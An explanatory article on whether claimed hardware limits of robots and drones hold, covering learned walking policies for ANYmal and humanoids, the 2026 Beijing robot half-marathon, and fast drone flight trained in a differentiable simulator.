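# Why Hardware Limits on Robots and Drones Keep Being Overturned by Learning

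## How people argue from hardware to what a robot cannot do

A robot senses its surroundings and acts on them under the control of a program, so what it can do depends on both its hardware and that program. No program can make a motor lift a load it is too weak for, but even a strong, precise arm needs a good program to do anything useful. People who build, buy or regulate robots often want to know what a machine could do before anyone has written the best program for it, and they may infer this from its motors, sensors, accuracy, computer or price. A *hardware ceiling* is the claim that a given machine cannot do a task, whatever program controls it. Better control software has overturned some of these ceilings in legged robots, drones and robot arms, while others still hold. Whether a ceiling holds matters for AI safety because an evaluator may want to argue that an AI system is acceptable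 on the ground that the machine it controls could not do serious harm.

### Bodies, policies and training

A controller's *embodiment* is the physical machine it acts through: the structure, motors, sensors, battery and onboard computer. The *specification* lists an embodiment's measurable properties, such as mass, payload, positioning accuracy, battery energy and camera resolution. The *policy* is the rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does next. It may be a page of hand-written code or a neural network with billions of parameters, and one embodiment can run either.

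Engineers used to write most policies by hand. To make a robot walk, they modelled the leg as something simpler, such as an inverted pendulum, and calculated the motion from equations. Scott Kuindersma, who spent many years at the robot maker Boston Dynamics, says in Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026) that this kind of modelling has "just gone by the wayside". Neural networks now learn the coordination and balance instead, in two main ways.

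*Imitation learning* trains a policy to reproduce recorded demonstrations. A person moves the robot through a task while a computer records the camera images and joint movements, and the policy learns to produce similar motions from similar views. Researchers at Stanford taught a wheeled, two-armed robot called Mobile ALOHA this way. According to Stanford's engineering school, they strapped themselves into a rig behind the robot's arms and guided it through a task about 50 times in a set environment, after which it could do the task alone.

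*Reinforcement learning* needs no demonstrations. The policy tries actions, receives a numerical reward (for distance walked without a fall, say) and shifts towards the actions that raised it. This takes a very large number of attempts, and the early ones are bad, so training on a physical robot is slow and breaks things. Engineers therefore often train the policy in a simulator and then run it on the real machine, which is called *sim-to-real transfer*. Every simulator differs a little from reality in things like friction, motor lag and lighting, and a policy can come to depend on the simulator's version of them. To counter this, engineers use *domain randomisation*, varying the floor's friction, the robot's mass, the delays and the look of the images from one simulated attempt to the next. A policy that copes with the whole range will probably cope with the real values too, if they fall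 within it.

### Capability as a maximum

Let S(π, B, E) be the average score that a policy π earns at some task with the embodiment B in the surroundings E. The machine's capability at the task is the best score that any policy could earn:

C(B, E) = max over all policies π of S(π, B, E)

Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, define nearly the same quantity. They use a supremum where the formula above has a maximum, because there may be no single best policy, and they let π be any function of all sensor readings so far. Their definition does not depend on how the policy was trained or how much computing power it needs.

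The surroundings belong in the formula because they alone can determine whether a robot can do a task. Roboticist Eric Jang's *Software and Hardware for General Robots* (2020) describes a clothes dryer whose door opens close to a wall. The PR2, a wheeled research robot with two arms, could not open that door without its own base getting in the way, though it might manage in a different laundry room.

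Every test of a robot runs a particular policy, so the score is a lower bound on C. If a robot stacks boxes successfully 60% of the time, its capability is at least 60% and may be higher. Someone who claims a hardware ceiling is claiming an upper bound, that C is below what the task requires. No number of failed tests can establish this, because C is the maximum over all policies, including those nobody has tried.

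The same asymmetry affects tests of AI models without bodies. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) argues that evaluations can establish that a system has an ability but not that it lacks one. Its example is a security benchmark on which the language model GPT-4 Turbo initially exploited only 5% of a class of software flaws. With new tools and prompts, the same model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them over several attempts.

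Researchers can sometimes prove an upper bound on a robot's performance, and Majumdar and colleagues show how to do so for sensors. Their bound depends on R, the best score the robot could get blind, by committing in advance to fixed actions, and on I, the information that the sensor's readings carry about the true state of the world. For a single decision scored between 0 and 1, no policy can score more than the largest p for which KL(p‖R) ≤ I. Here KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different a coin with probability p of landing heads is from one with probability R. If the sensor carries no information, I is zero and p equals R, so the robot can do no better than it would blind.

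They applied this to a simulated robot that had to choose one of ten preset motions to get past six randomly placed pillars. With a depth sensor that measured distance along 5 rays, no policy could avoid a collision more than 79% of the time on average (with 95% confidence). A neural network using a 50-ray sensor avoided one about 86% of the time. The 79% bound is a real hardware limit, but proving it required a statistical model of the sensor, the obstacles and the available motions. People who say that a robot cannot do something seldom have anything comparable.

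### Four forms of the argument

Hardware ceilings rest on quite different kinds of evidence, and it takes different evidence to refute them.

A *physical bound* follows from physical law. The usual example is the power a drone needs to hover. Another comes from work on fast flight that Majumdar and colleagues cite, which shows that a forest of randomly placed obstacles has a critical speed above which, with probability one, no infinite collision-free path exists. A better policy cannot overcome this bound unless someone finds a false premise or changes the machine, the forest or the task. Changing the task may be enough, because the theorem covers only endless flight, and a drone above the critical speed may still get across a small wood.

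A *component claim* is that the task needs a certain part, or a part of a certain quality. Jang made one in November 2020, writing that no hardware then on the market could cook for people, and that a robot meant for any task in human spaces would have to be an adult-sized humanoid with two legs and five fingers on each hand. The roboticist Rodney Brooks made another when he argued that dexterous hands need a sense of touch. Tesla and Waymo disagree about a third, that a self-driving car cannot be safe enough with cameras alone.

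A single machine that does a task without a particular part refutes the claim that the task requires that part. Mobile ALOHA, which has wheels and simple grippers, learned to sauté shrimp, so legs and fingers were evidently not necessary for that dish. This doesn't refute Jang's broader claim, because one dish is only a small part of a household's cooking.

Claims that a robot needs a particular part are easy to get wrong, because evidence that robots do better with the part is not evidence that they fail without it. *Information Requirements of Collision-Based Micromanipulation* (2020) uses *robot dominance*, a formal way to compare robots in which one dominates another if it can simulate the other. In that framework, adding abilities to a robot never hurts, whether or not the robot needs them. On a real drone it may hurt, since every added sensor has weight.

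A toy problem from Majumdar and colleagues shows how little sensing a task may need. A robot starts somewhere on a short row of cells, with lava in one and a goal in another. Moving left, right, right brings it to the goal from every starting cell, so it doesn't need to know where it is, though that might seem necessary. With a sensor that returns only noise, this blind policy scores 3.425, compared with a proven upper bound of 3.5 for any policy using that sensor.

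A *track-record claim* infers that a machine cannot do a task from the fact that no controller has yet done it on such a machine. Kemp, Edsinger and Torres-Jara (2007), in *Challenges for robot manipulation*, wrote that no robot of the time could fetch a person a glass of water outside a carefully controlled setting. One success in an ordinary kitchen would refute this. The claim was reasonable as a report on the robots of 2007 and as a forecast for the next year or two, but it is weak evidence about hardware because it covers only the policies people had tried. Kemp and colleagues seem to have been aware of this, since they wrote that everyday tasks would stump the best robot "bodies and brains" and did not blame the bodies.

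People who argue from cost accept that some machine could do the task but deny that an affordable one could. In the notation above, their claim concerns the highest C(B, E) among all embodiments below a given price. Stanford's PR1, a prototype household robot, cost $50,000, which would have been too expensive for most households. Kenneth Salisbury, the professor who led the project, estimated in Stanford Engineering's *Project aims to accelerate development of personal robotics* that mass use would lower the price to between $10,000 and $15,000. Either a cheaper machine that does the task or a fall in the price of the parts refutes a cost claim, so the claim can go out of date without any progress in control.

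### The teleoperation test

*Teleoperation*, in which a person directly controls a robot from a distance, is a quick way to test many supposed hardware ceilings. If a person can do the task through the robot's own sensors and motors, the hardware is sufficient and the robot lacked a controller. This follows from the formula because an operator who watches the robot's camera images and sends it commands counts as a policy, with observations as input and actions as output. Whatever the operator achieves is therefore a lower bound on C(B, E).

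The PR1 is the standard early example. Salisbury's group chose its strength and range of motion by looking at everyday objects such as a frying pan, doorknobs and a jug of milk. Springs counterbalanced the arms so that modest motors could move them safely near people, and each arm could hold about 12 pounds. Stanford's *The making of PR1 (aka “Rosie”)* lists videos in which the robot cleans up a room, unloads a dishwasher and brings someone a beer. The Stanford Personal Robotics Program notes beside the videos that a person was driving the robot in all of them.

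The group published its paper on the robot in 2008, a year after Kemp and colleagues wrote about the glass of water. The arms and grippers for a good deal of housework therefore already existed, but the controller took much longer. Salisbury's lab later sent a PR2, the PR1's successor, to buy coffee from a barista who had never dealt with a robot. According to Stanford Magazine's *The Challenge at Hand*, the errand drew on more than a decade of work by at least a dozen collaborators. In 2020, Jang looked back at a 2008 video of a teleoperated robot tidying a room and found it sobering how little had changed.

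The test has limits even when the operator succeeds. A human operator brings a lifetime of judgement about what things are, how they break and what to do when a plan goes wrong. Success shows that a suitable policy exists, but not that anyone can write or train it, or that a computer small enough for the robot could run it. MIT Technology Review's *Teleoperated Design Revealed for Assistant Robots* (2009) describes Readybot, a cleaning robot that worked partly on its own and called a remote supervisor when it met something tricky, such as a cabinet door. The supervisor then chose or refined one of several pieces of prepared code, so the person supplied mostly judgement and hardly any hand movement.

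The operator must also see only what the robot's cameras show. Mobile ALOHA's operators stood directly behind its arms and watched the work with their own eyes, so their success is better evidence that the motors and grippers were adequate than that the cameras were. Jang raises a similar doubt about a video in which Stretch, a robot with a single telescoping arm, unloads a dryer. A person can operate it to do this, but the camera probably cannot see inside the drum, so the robot would have trouble checking for laundry left behind.

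If a robot fails at a task under remote control, that is weak evidence that its hardware can't do the task. Signals take time to travel and people take time to react, and these delays matter a great deal for a fast drone or a robot about to fall over. The operator may also get no touch feedback, or have to steer a dozen joints with a joystick. An onboard computer has none of these handicaps, so the same machine may be capable of far more under a different policy.

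### Is robotics short of hardware or of software?

Roboticists have long disagreed about whether hardware or software holds the field back. Those who blame software point mainly to what robots can do when a person controls them remotely. Russ Tedrake, a roboticist at MIT, told Quanta Magazine that present hardware is "incredibly capable" with a human brain in control, and that people who blame it are making excuses. Karol Hausman argues in Sequoia Capital's *Training General Robots for Any Task* that robotics has always been "bottlenecked on intelligence". He says that robots could clean a whole house more than a decade ago if a person drove them, and that even simple robots still perform worse on their own than with a human operator. Hausman's company, Physical Intelligence, builds general-purpose policies for robots, so it has a commercial interest in this answer, but the observation about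 old robots does not depend on that interest.

Sangbae Kim, also at MIT, makes the best case for hardware. He developed electric motors for legged robots that yield when something pushes back. Kim told Quanta Magazine that reinforcement learning is an old idea and people had tried it on robots before, but with conventional motors the robot broke whenever the policy made a mistake. Learning solved much of the problem of walking on two legs, he said, "but the hardware was the enabler". Kuindersma adds that video and recorded demonstrations lack many of the signals a robot would need to learn how hard to push. Many robots get round this by moving slowly, so that a small position error does less damage, but this is a poor solution for a robot meant to work at human speed.

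Comparisons with animals do not settle the question for either side. *Why can animals outrun robots?* (Burden, 2024) describes a review that compared engineered power sources, frames, motors, sensors and controllers with their biological counterparts. Animals' advantage in running seemed to come from how their parts fit together, and was not explained by inferior parts in robots. Energy storage was among the exceptions, because metabolism gives an animal nearly two orders of magnitude more range without refuelling than a battery gives a robot, although this advantage disappears where the robot can recharge along the way. The paper also mentions a parasitic wasp that destroys more than 7,000 of its roughly 7,400 neurons as it matures and can still fly and find a host, which suggests that very little computation may be enough if the body is suited to the task and used well.

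Tedrake and Kim are largely answering different questions. Teleoperation is evidence about C(B, E), the best a body could do under any policy. Kim is concerned with how people find a good policy. A body that survives ten thousand falls makes that search far easier, even if a more fragile one could, in principle, walk just as well. Shared equipment also helps the search. Robot and Chisel's *Blast From the Past* (2020), a roboticist's recollection of the field, describes doctoral students who spent years rewriting basic code before ROS, a shared software framework, and who had few shared robots to run their code on before the PR2.

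Robot hardware and control policies have improved together, so a robot's new success does not by itself show that a previously claimed hardware limit was false. The clearest refutations come from new policies that succeeded on old machines, or on machines with worse specifications than people had thought the task required.

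## Legged robots: from slow walking to a record half-marathon

Most legged robots have used hydraulics or electric motors. Hydraulic robots run on conventional fuel, which holds a lot of energy for its weight, but they make noise and smoke and usually weigh more than 40 kg. Electric robots can work indoors but have other weaknesses. *Learning Agile and Dynamic Motor Skills for Legged Robots* (Hwangbo, Lee and colleagues, 2019) describes those of ANYmal, an electric four-legged robot the size of a medium dog. Each of its 12 joints contains a spring, which helps the robot survive impacts and measure torque (turning force) accurately, but the complicated design raises the cost and reduces the power output. The joints also made it hard to train a policy in simulation, because nobody had equations that predicted accurately enough how they would respond to a command. Earlier researchers had transferred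 a walking policy learned in simulation to a robot called Minitaur, but its motors drive the legs directly and are much easier to model.

Poor terrain sensing was another worry. Kumar, Fu and colleagues (2021) wrote in *RMA* that a truly reliable walking robot would need an onboard camera as well as a sense of its own joints. They made this component claim about their own robot, which had no camera.

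ANYmal's speed ceiling was only implicit in how engineers built and used it. Hwangbo and colleagues did not say that its motors ruled out any particular speed. The engineers had designed the robot to be robust and versatile, and its speed record was 1.2 m/s, an ordinary human walking pace. Some electric robots were already much faster, including the MIT Cheetah, which ran at over 5 m/s, so ANYmal's slowness was little evidence of a limit on electric legs in general.

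### Training a walking policy in simulation

A simulated robot has to respond to commands much as the real one does. The rigid parts of the legs are easy to simulate from known physics. The torque that a command produces is harder to simulate, because it depends on friction, the spring, communication delays and the motor's own software. Hwangbo and colleagues measured the combined effect instead of writing equations for it. They made ANYmal's feet trace waves of varying size and frequency, pushed the robot by hand, and recorded the joints for less than four minutes. Reading each of the 12 joints 400 times a second gave them more than a million samples.

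A small neural network then learned to predict a joint's torque from the joint's speed and position error (how far it was from the commanded angle), using current values and those from the previous 0.02 seconds. On recordings not used in training, its average error was 0.74 newton-metres (N·m), compared with 3.55 N·m for a model that assumed the motor would deliver any torque instantly.

They put this motor model into the simulator and made 30 versions of the robot, varying the masses of its parts by up to 15% and shifting their centres of mass by up to 2 cm. The simulation ran about a thousand times faster than real time on an ordinary desktop computer, and no policy took more than eleven hours to train.

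Two years later the same training took minutes. Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning*, simulated thousands of ANYmals at once on a single graphics processor. All the robots run the same policy. Its inputs are the robot's velocity, the direction of gravity, the joint angles and speeds, its own previous output, and 108 measurements of the height of the surrounding ground. Its output is a target angle for each joint. A simple controller turns the target into a torque, and Kumar and colleagues give the usual rule:

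τ = K_p (q* − q) − K_d q̇

Here q is the joint's angle, q* is the target angle and q̇ is the joint's speed. The constant K_p sets how stiffly the joint pulls towards the target, and K_d sets how strongly it resists fast movement.

Rudin and colleagues used a reward that is the sum of nine terms. The main ones reward the robot for moving at the commanded speed, and others penalise large torques, jerky motion and collisions. When Kumar and colleagues applied their full penalties from the start of training, their simulated robot learned to stand still, because every movement incurred a penalty. They solved this by starting with very small penalties and raising them gradually.

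After each robot has taken a number of simulated steps, the algorithm pools their experience and adjusts the policy. The amount of data per adjustment is the number of robots times the number of steps each one takes, so with more robots, each can take fewer steps. But Rudin and colleagues found that learning suffered when each robot took fewer than 25 consecutive steps, or half a second of simulated time, because the results of an action take a while to show.

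They also matched the terrain to each robot's progress. A robot that crossed its terrain moved to a harder one, with stair heights rising from 5 to 20 cm and slopes from 0 to 25 degrees. A robot that covered less than half its target distance moved to an easier one. The simulator also varied the floor's friction, added noise to the sensor readings and pushed every robot every ten seconds. A policy for flat ground took under four minutes to train, and one for rough ground took under twenty. Earlier learned policies for rough terrain had taken between 12 and 120 hours.

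The last step is to copy the finished network onto the robot. Hwangbo and colleagues' network took 25 microseconds to compute each command and used about 0.1% of ANYmal's onboard computing power. The controllers it replaced often needed a hundred times as much, because they solved equations of motion while the robot was walking.

### New policies on existing machines

ANYmal's new policy ran at 1.5 m/s, 25% faster than the previous record on that robot, and reached the joints' maximum torque (40 N·m) and maximum speed. The old record was only a lower bound on C(B, E), set by the best controller engineers had written by hand. Even 1.5 m/s may not be the maximum. Joints at their limits leave less room for improvement, but a different gait might get more speed out of them, and Hwangbo and colleagues suspected that the learned gait was one of several near-optimal ones.

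The learned motor model was essential to this result. When the researchers repeated the training with the instant-torque model, or with equations they had tuned for more than a week, the robot fell at the first step. The springy joints had been a real obstacle, and the team overcame it without changing them.

Another policy enabled ANYmal to get up after a fall. The team laid the robot in nine random positions, one of them almost upside down, and it righted itself every time. No one had achieved this before on a four-legged robot of comparable complexity. The policies kept working for over three months, during which the robot gained about 2 kg of equipment and a drive with a spring three times as stiff.

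Kumar and colleagues worked with the A1, a relatively cheap 12 kg robot from the Chinese company Unitree, and did not measure its motors. Their method, *rapid motor adaptation*, instead estimates the robot's condition and surroundings as it walks. In simulation, the policy first trains with information that no real robot would have, such as the friction of the ground, the weight on the robot's back and the strength of each motor. One network compresses this information into eight numbers. Another then learns to estimate them from the last half-second of commands and movements, which is possible because a leg on oil or under a heavy load responds differently from a leg on dry concrete. On the real robot, the estimate updates ten times a second and the policy acts a hundred times a second.

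In simulation, the robot succeeded in 73.5% of trials with the estimate, 76.2% with the true information, and 52.1% with no adaptation. The A1 has no sensor for friction or the weight of its load, but such sensors would probably have added little, because the robot did almost as well with the estimate as with the true information.

Outdoors, the A1 crossed sand, mud and tall grass without a failure. It got over piles of pebbles and cement in 80% of trials and down the steps of a hiking trail in 70%, though it had not trained on stairs. It moved slowly because the reward used in training stopped increasing above 0.35 m/s. The result shows that a legged robot can go down stairs without vision, but it failed too often to be reliable, which is consistent with what Kumar and colleagues said about reliability.

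Their payload test compared the A1 with Unitree's advertised payload of 5 kg. With Unitree's own controller, the robot could carry more than that, but its performance began to decline at 8 kg. With the learned policy, it carried up to 12 kg, equal to its own weight, with a high success rate. The walks were three metres long, with about five trials per condition. Manufacturers also often leave a margin for wear and rough handling, so 5 kg may never have been meant as a maximum. Still, anyone who took it as the most an A1 could carry would have been wrong by more than a factor of two.

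Later policies also ran their robots at the limits of the hardware. *ANYmal Parkour* (2023) describes a newer model, ANYmal D, using a motor's full torque to climb onto a platform 0.9 m high.

### From four legs to two

Two-legged robots took longer, mainly because they fall over more easily. *Adapting Rapid Motor Adaptation for Bipedal Robots* (2022) notes that learned policies for bipeds had not yet coped with unfamiliar conditions as well as those for quadrupeds. The early exception was Cassie, a pair of robotic legs that ran 5 km outdoors in 2021 using a policy trained in simulation. Jonathan Hurst, who helped create Cassie, says in Scientific American's *A robot ran a half marathon faster than a human* (2026) that he believes it was the first biped to run outdoors with reinforcement learning. He adds that hardly anyone noticed apart from perhaps six people in robotics who had not realised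 that the method could control a real robot.

Humanoids, which also have to balance a torso and arms, were further behind. In September 2025, *Chasing Stability* reported that humanoid running was still largely missing from the research literature. The paper also reported that an earlier family of controllers needed a lot of onboard computing power and had not produced running.

This changed quickly, and much of the progress came on one commercial robot, Unitree's G1. Olkin, Compton and colleagues (*Chasing Autonomy*, 2026) ran a G1 at up to 3.3 m/s in March and covered hundreds of metres outdoors. In May, Wei, Huang and colleagues (*SPRINT*, 2026) reported a peak of 6 m/s on the same model. The first team wanted a controllable run over a distance and the second a sprint, so the difference doesn't cleanly measure progress in software. But both speeds are lower bounds on what a G1 can do,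 and a buyer who relied on the first result would have underestimated the robot's top speed by nearly half.

### The Beijing half-marathon

The best-known results come from a half-marathon for humanoid robots in Beijing's E-Town district. At the first race, in 2025, only 6 of the 21 robots finished, according to Smithsonian magazine's *A Humanoid Robot Just Beat the Human World Record* (2026). The winner, Tiangong Ultra from the Beijing Humanoid Robot Innovation Center, took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds. On 19 April 2026, more than 100 teams entered, and Lightning, built by the phone maker Honor, won in 50:26. Jacob Kiplimo of Uganda had set the human record of 57:20 in Lisbon the month before.

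An Honor robot under remote control finished even sooner, in 48:19. To favour autonomy, the organisers multiplied the times of remotely controlled robots by 1.2, which turned 48:19 into about 57:59 (Beijing government, *Who is Winner?*, 2026). Some accounts treat the two machines as different designs. Jones (2026), in *Robot runners beat humans in Beijing half-marathon*, calls the autonomous one Shandian and the other Lightning, but *shandian* is the Chinese word for lightning.

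Over the course's 21.0975 km, the times correspond to these average speeds:

| Runner | Time | Average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Tiangong Ultra, 2025 | 2:40:42 | 2.19 m/s (7.9 km/h) |
| Jacob Kiplimo, human record | 57:20 | 6.13 m/s (22.1 km/h) |
| Lightning, autonomous, 2026 | 50:26 | 6.97 m/s (25.1 km/h) |
| Honor robot, remotely controlled, 2026 | 48:19 | 7.28 m/s (26.2 km/h) |

The winning speed rose about 3.2-fold in a year. The remotely controlled robot was only 4% faster than the autonomous one, so navigating without a person seems to have added little time on this course. The comparison is rough because Lightning lost some time when it hit a barricade near the end, fell and needed people to help it up.

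The race measured speed in one very favourable environment, the E in C(B, E), where navigation was easier than on an ordinary street. The course had slopes, curves and narrow sections, but barriers kept the human runners away, the teams had mapped and rehearsed the route, and support crews followed the robots. Rodney Brooks told Scientific American that the race was a publicity stunt, because the robots had no contact with people and showed no safety at all. He argued that people who see a robot do one thing well assume it has the general competence of a human who could do the same. Alan Fern of Oregon State University, who helped build Cassie, was milder. He accepted that the robots were autonomous for that particular task and compared them to the first cars that could keep to a lane.

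### Learning or new hardware?

Honor's engineers have mostly credited the robot's hardware. Du Xiaodi, a test development engineer, said in Associated Press' *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026) that the team had modelled the robot on outstanding athletes, with legs about 95 cm long and a powerful liquid-cooling system. According to EqualOcean, the designers moved the joints' centres of rotation to get this effective leg length. Another Honor engineer said in Yicai Global's *Honor's Robot Smashes Human Record at World's Second Half-Marathon for Androids* (2026) that the motors reach a peak torque of 400 N·m and that the cooling system pumps more than four litres a minute. That torque is ten times the limit of ANYmal's joints, though Honor's robot is much larger.

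Honor has given some credit to software too. When Lightning ran 400 m in 40.6 seconds in August 2026, 凤凰网's *打破人类400米世界纪录！荣耀自研机器人闪电跑出40.6秒* (2026) attributed the robot's sustained power to its joints and cooling, and its fast start, long quick strides and steady posture to a "dynamic motion control algorithm" that it did not explain. Testing must have helped as well, since Caixin Global (2026) reports that the team ran 40,000 tests over 3,000 km.

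Outside experts broadly agree that hardware changed more than control did between the two races. Fern thinks Lightning was probably trained in simulation, as Cassie was, but that this involved no scientific advance. He credits "good old-fashioned engineering and investment" for machines that held together where earlier ones broke. Yanran Ding of the University of Michigan told Scientific American that motors had long been good enough for short runs, but that cooling limited longer ones. He also noted that the fastest robots have huge hip and knee motors and light shins and feet, which waste less energy each time a foot hits the ground.

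None of this gives a percentage, and it is worth seeing why one would be hard to find. Let B₀ and π₀ be the 2025 winner's embodiment and policy, let B₁ and π₁ be the 2026 winner's, and let S be average speed on the course. The gain then splits into two parts:

S(π₁, B₁) − S(π₀, B₀) = (S(π₁, B₀) − S(π₀, B₀)) + (S(π₁, B₁) − S(π₁, B₀))

The first part is what the new policy would add on the old robot, and the second is what the new robot adds once it has the new policy. The races supply S(π₀, B₀), which is 2.19 m/s, and S(π₁, B₁), which is 6.97 m/s. Nobody has published S(π₁, B₀), the speed of the old robot with the new control method. (A policy trained for one body would probably fall over in another, so a fair test would retrain it for the old robot.)

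Even with that number, the answer would depend on the order of the changes. Suppose the old robot overheats at any higher speed, whatever policy it runs, and the old policy can't control stronger motors well enough to benefit from them. Then whichever is upgraded first, the hardware or the policy, adds nothing by itself. The whole gain appears with the second upgrade, which seems to deserve all the credit. Since both upgrades are necessary, neither has a fixed share of the gain.

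*Push the Limit* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides better-controlled evidence because it used the same method to train policies for two humanoids. A robot 1.8 m tall ran 100 m in 14 seconds, an average of 7.14 m/s. A smaller one, 1.36 m tall and with weaker motors, took 22 seconds, or 4.55 m/s. The body therefore accounts for the difference of about 2.6 m/s. The researchers concluded that joint torque, not learning, limited the top speed. At the highest speed they tested on hardware, the taller robot's hips and knees used about 99% of their available torque, and relaxing the torque limits in simulation made the robot run faster.

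They also kept the body fixed and changed the software. In simulation, replacing the part of the network that interprets recent movements with a simpler design lowered the top speed from about 6.5 to 6.0 m/s, a small loss by comparison. Software mattered far more on bends. At 6.5 m/s, the robot could run in a circle with a radius of 24 m when trained with their reward for turning, compared with 147 m under the conventional reward. The same robot could therefore appear limited by its motors when running straight but by its controller when turning.

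How far a robot can run before overheating can depend on its control software as well as its hardware. *Autonomous Track Racing with a Commercially Available Humanoid* (Inami, Sato and colleagues, 2026) describes entering a G1 in races in Beijing in August 2026. At first, the robot's motors overheated and shut down after about 50 m. The team trained a new policy with a penalty on hip torque, wrote a program that slowed the robot when it got hot, and attached plates to carry heat away from the motors. The G1 then ran 1,500 m in 7:43.89, an average of 3.23 m/s, and finished with its motor electronics one degree below the temperature at which the program would have slowed it down.

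The team changed the software and the hardware together and could not test each alone, so nobody knows whether the plates were necessary. A policy may be able to prevent much of the heating by using less torque, because the heat from a motor's electrical resistance grows roughly with the square of its torque. ANYmal's learned policy walked with straighter knees and used 23% to 36% less torque than the hand-designed controllers at the same speeds. If that saving were even across the stride, resistive heating would fall by about 41% to 59% with no new cooling.

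Lightning's time, then, refutes claims about a whole class of machines, such as the claim that no electric humanoid could run a half-marathon faster than a person. It does not refute any limit claimed for Tiangong Ultra as it stood in 2025, because such a limit would concern C(B₀, E), and Lightning's run gives a lower bound only on C(B₁, E). With a better policy, the 2025 robot might have run the course in an hour, or its motors might have overheated in the first kilometre. To find out, someone would have to put a new policy on the old machine, as Hwangbo and colleagues did with ANYmal.

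Robots with the same name may have different hardware. Global Times' *Half-marathon champion robot 'Lightning' to take on record-holder 'Tiangong'* (2026) reports that a Tiangong Ultra ran 100 m in 8.86 seconds in August 2026, or 11.3 m/s, about five times the speed at which a robot of that name had won the half-marathon sixteen months earlier. A sprint is a different task, and manufacturers often change a robot's motors, cooling and weight without changing its name. Huang and colleagues' taller robot weighed 70 kg in most of their experiments, but for the timed sprint they used a version that was 10 kg lighter.

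## Fast drone flight with one camera and a cheap computer

Drone races come closer than the half-marathon to separating software from hardware, because organisers have often given every team the same machine. The supposed limit on drones was sensing and computing more than motors. A small quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, has enough thrust to fly at 20 m/s, but to fly that fast by itself among trees or through gates, it seemed to need either external cameras to track it or heavy sensors and a power-hungry graphics processor on board.

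Engineers made this component claim only implicitly, by how they equipped their drones. *Back to Newton's Laws* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) cites several leading systems that relied on expensive graphics processors. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) notes that in racing, neural networks that commanded the motors directly had until then relied on external tracking to locate the drone.

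Human pilots had already given reason to doubt the claim about sensors. In first-person-view racing, the pilot steers by remote control while wearing goggles that show the picture from a camera on the front of the drone (DeGeurin, 2026, *An AI-racing drone beat the best humans and set a world record*). This showed that one camera was enough for racing, but not that a computer light enough for the drone to carry could replace the pilot.

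### Delay and error in the older software

The older software worked in four stages. It estimated the drone's position, mapped the obstacles, planned a path around them and controlled the motors to follow it. Each stage had to wait for the one before it, and errors in one stage carried over to the next.

If the stages together take T seconds, a drone flying at speed v covers vT metres before it responds to an image. If the delay is 0.2 seconds, that is 0.6 m at 3 m/s and 4 m at 20 m/s. Errors also add up from one stage to the next. A drone that misjudges its own position by 30 cm will put a tree 30 cm out of place on its map, and may then plan a path that clips the trunk. Speed also makes the first stage less accurate, because the images blur and consecutive ones overlap less.

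More computing power shortens the delay, and external tracking removes most of the position error, so both were sensible remedies for this kind of software. When Zhang and colleagues tested a four-stage system called Ego v2 in simulation, it did fairly well below about 3 m/s and much worse as the target speed rose. Estimating the drone's position used more of its processor than all the other stages combined, even when a graphics processor shared the work. These findings apply to only one kind of policy, however.

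### Training through the physics

Zhang and colleagues replaced the four stages with one neural network. Its main input is a depth image, which gives the distance to whatever is at each pixel, and its output is the strength and direction of the thrust the drone should produce. They trained it in a *differentiable* simulator, which consists of equations whose derivatives a computer can calculate. The computer can therefore work out directly how a small change to each of the network's weights would alter the flight. Reinforcement learning, which they didn't use, treats the simulator as a black box and has to estimate from many noisy attempts which changes would help.

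The simulator treats the drone as a single point with mass. In each time step Δt of 1/15 of a second, its velocity v and position p change according to its acceleration a:

vₖ₊₁ = vₖ + ½(aₖ + aₖ₊₁)Δt

pₖ₊₁ = pₖ + vₖΔt + ½aₖΔt²

The simulator computes the drone's acceleration from thrust and air drag. To imitate a real flight controller, it delays each thrust command by 1/15 of a second and then smooths it. A quadrotor can only push along its own upward axis, so the direction of the thrust determines the tilt, and the simulator needs no separate equations for it. The obstacles are randomly placed planes, boxes, balls and cylinders. The policy worked on a real drone even though the simulator was very crude, contrary to what Zhang and colleagues describe as a common belief that the simulator must be highly realistic.

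Training runs 64 simulated flights at a time, each lasting ten seconds. The computer adds up a penalty, the *loss*, over each flight and passes its gradient backwards through the 150 time steps to the network's weights. For each pair of an action at step i and a consequence at step k, the calculation multiplies together one derivative for every step in between:

∂xₖ/∂xₖ₋₁ · ∂xₖ₋₁/∂xₖ₋₂ · … · ∂xᵢ₊₁/∂xᵢ

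Here x is the drone's state (its position and velocity). A small push now moves the drone a little in the next moment and a lot several seconds later, so distant effects dominate the gradient. Over a long flight, the gradient becomes so large that training is unstable, a problem known as *exploding gradients*. The gradient also trains the network to avoid trees that the camera cannot yet see.

Zhang and colleagues multiply each derivative in the chain by e^(−αΔt), with α = 0.92. A consequence one second ahead then counts for 40% of its original weight, and one five seconds ahead for 1%. In a simplified version of the problem, the effect of a push on position grows in proportion to the elapsed time t, so the signal that reaches the network is proportional to t·e^(−αt), which peaks at t = 1/α, or about 1.1 seconds ahead. At 10 m/s, the drone travels 11 m in that time, and it has a fair chance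 of seeing an obstacle at that distance. Without the decay, the policy learned more slowly and failed at higher speeds.

The loss has four terms:

L = L_v + 2L_c + 0.01L_a + 0.001L_j

L_v measures the difference between the requested velocity and the drone's velocity averaged over two seconds. The averaging lets the drone brake or swerve briefly. L_c penalises closeness to the nearest obstacle and rises steeply near contact. It is multiplied by the speed of approach, so a drone that hovers beside a wall or moves away from it incurs no penalty. L_a and L_j keep the flight smooth by penalising acceleration and jerk (how quickly the acceleration changes).

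In their comparison, this method needed about a tenth as many simulated samples as a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Others have since found different ways to control the gradients. In *Learning Vision-Based Agile Gap Traversal*, Gerdpratoom, Sun and colleagues (2026) pass the gradients through only a short stretch of flight and train a second network to estimate how well the rest of the flight will go.

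### Forest flights on a $21 computer

The finished policy ran on a Mango Pi, an 11 g computer with no separate graphics card. It cost $21, less than 5% of the price of the graphics boards in earlier systems. The whole drone weighed 365 g.

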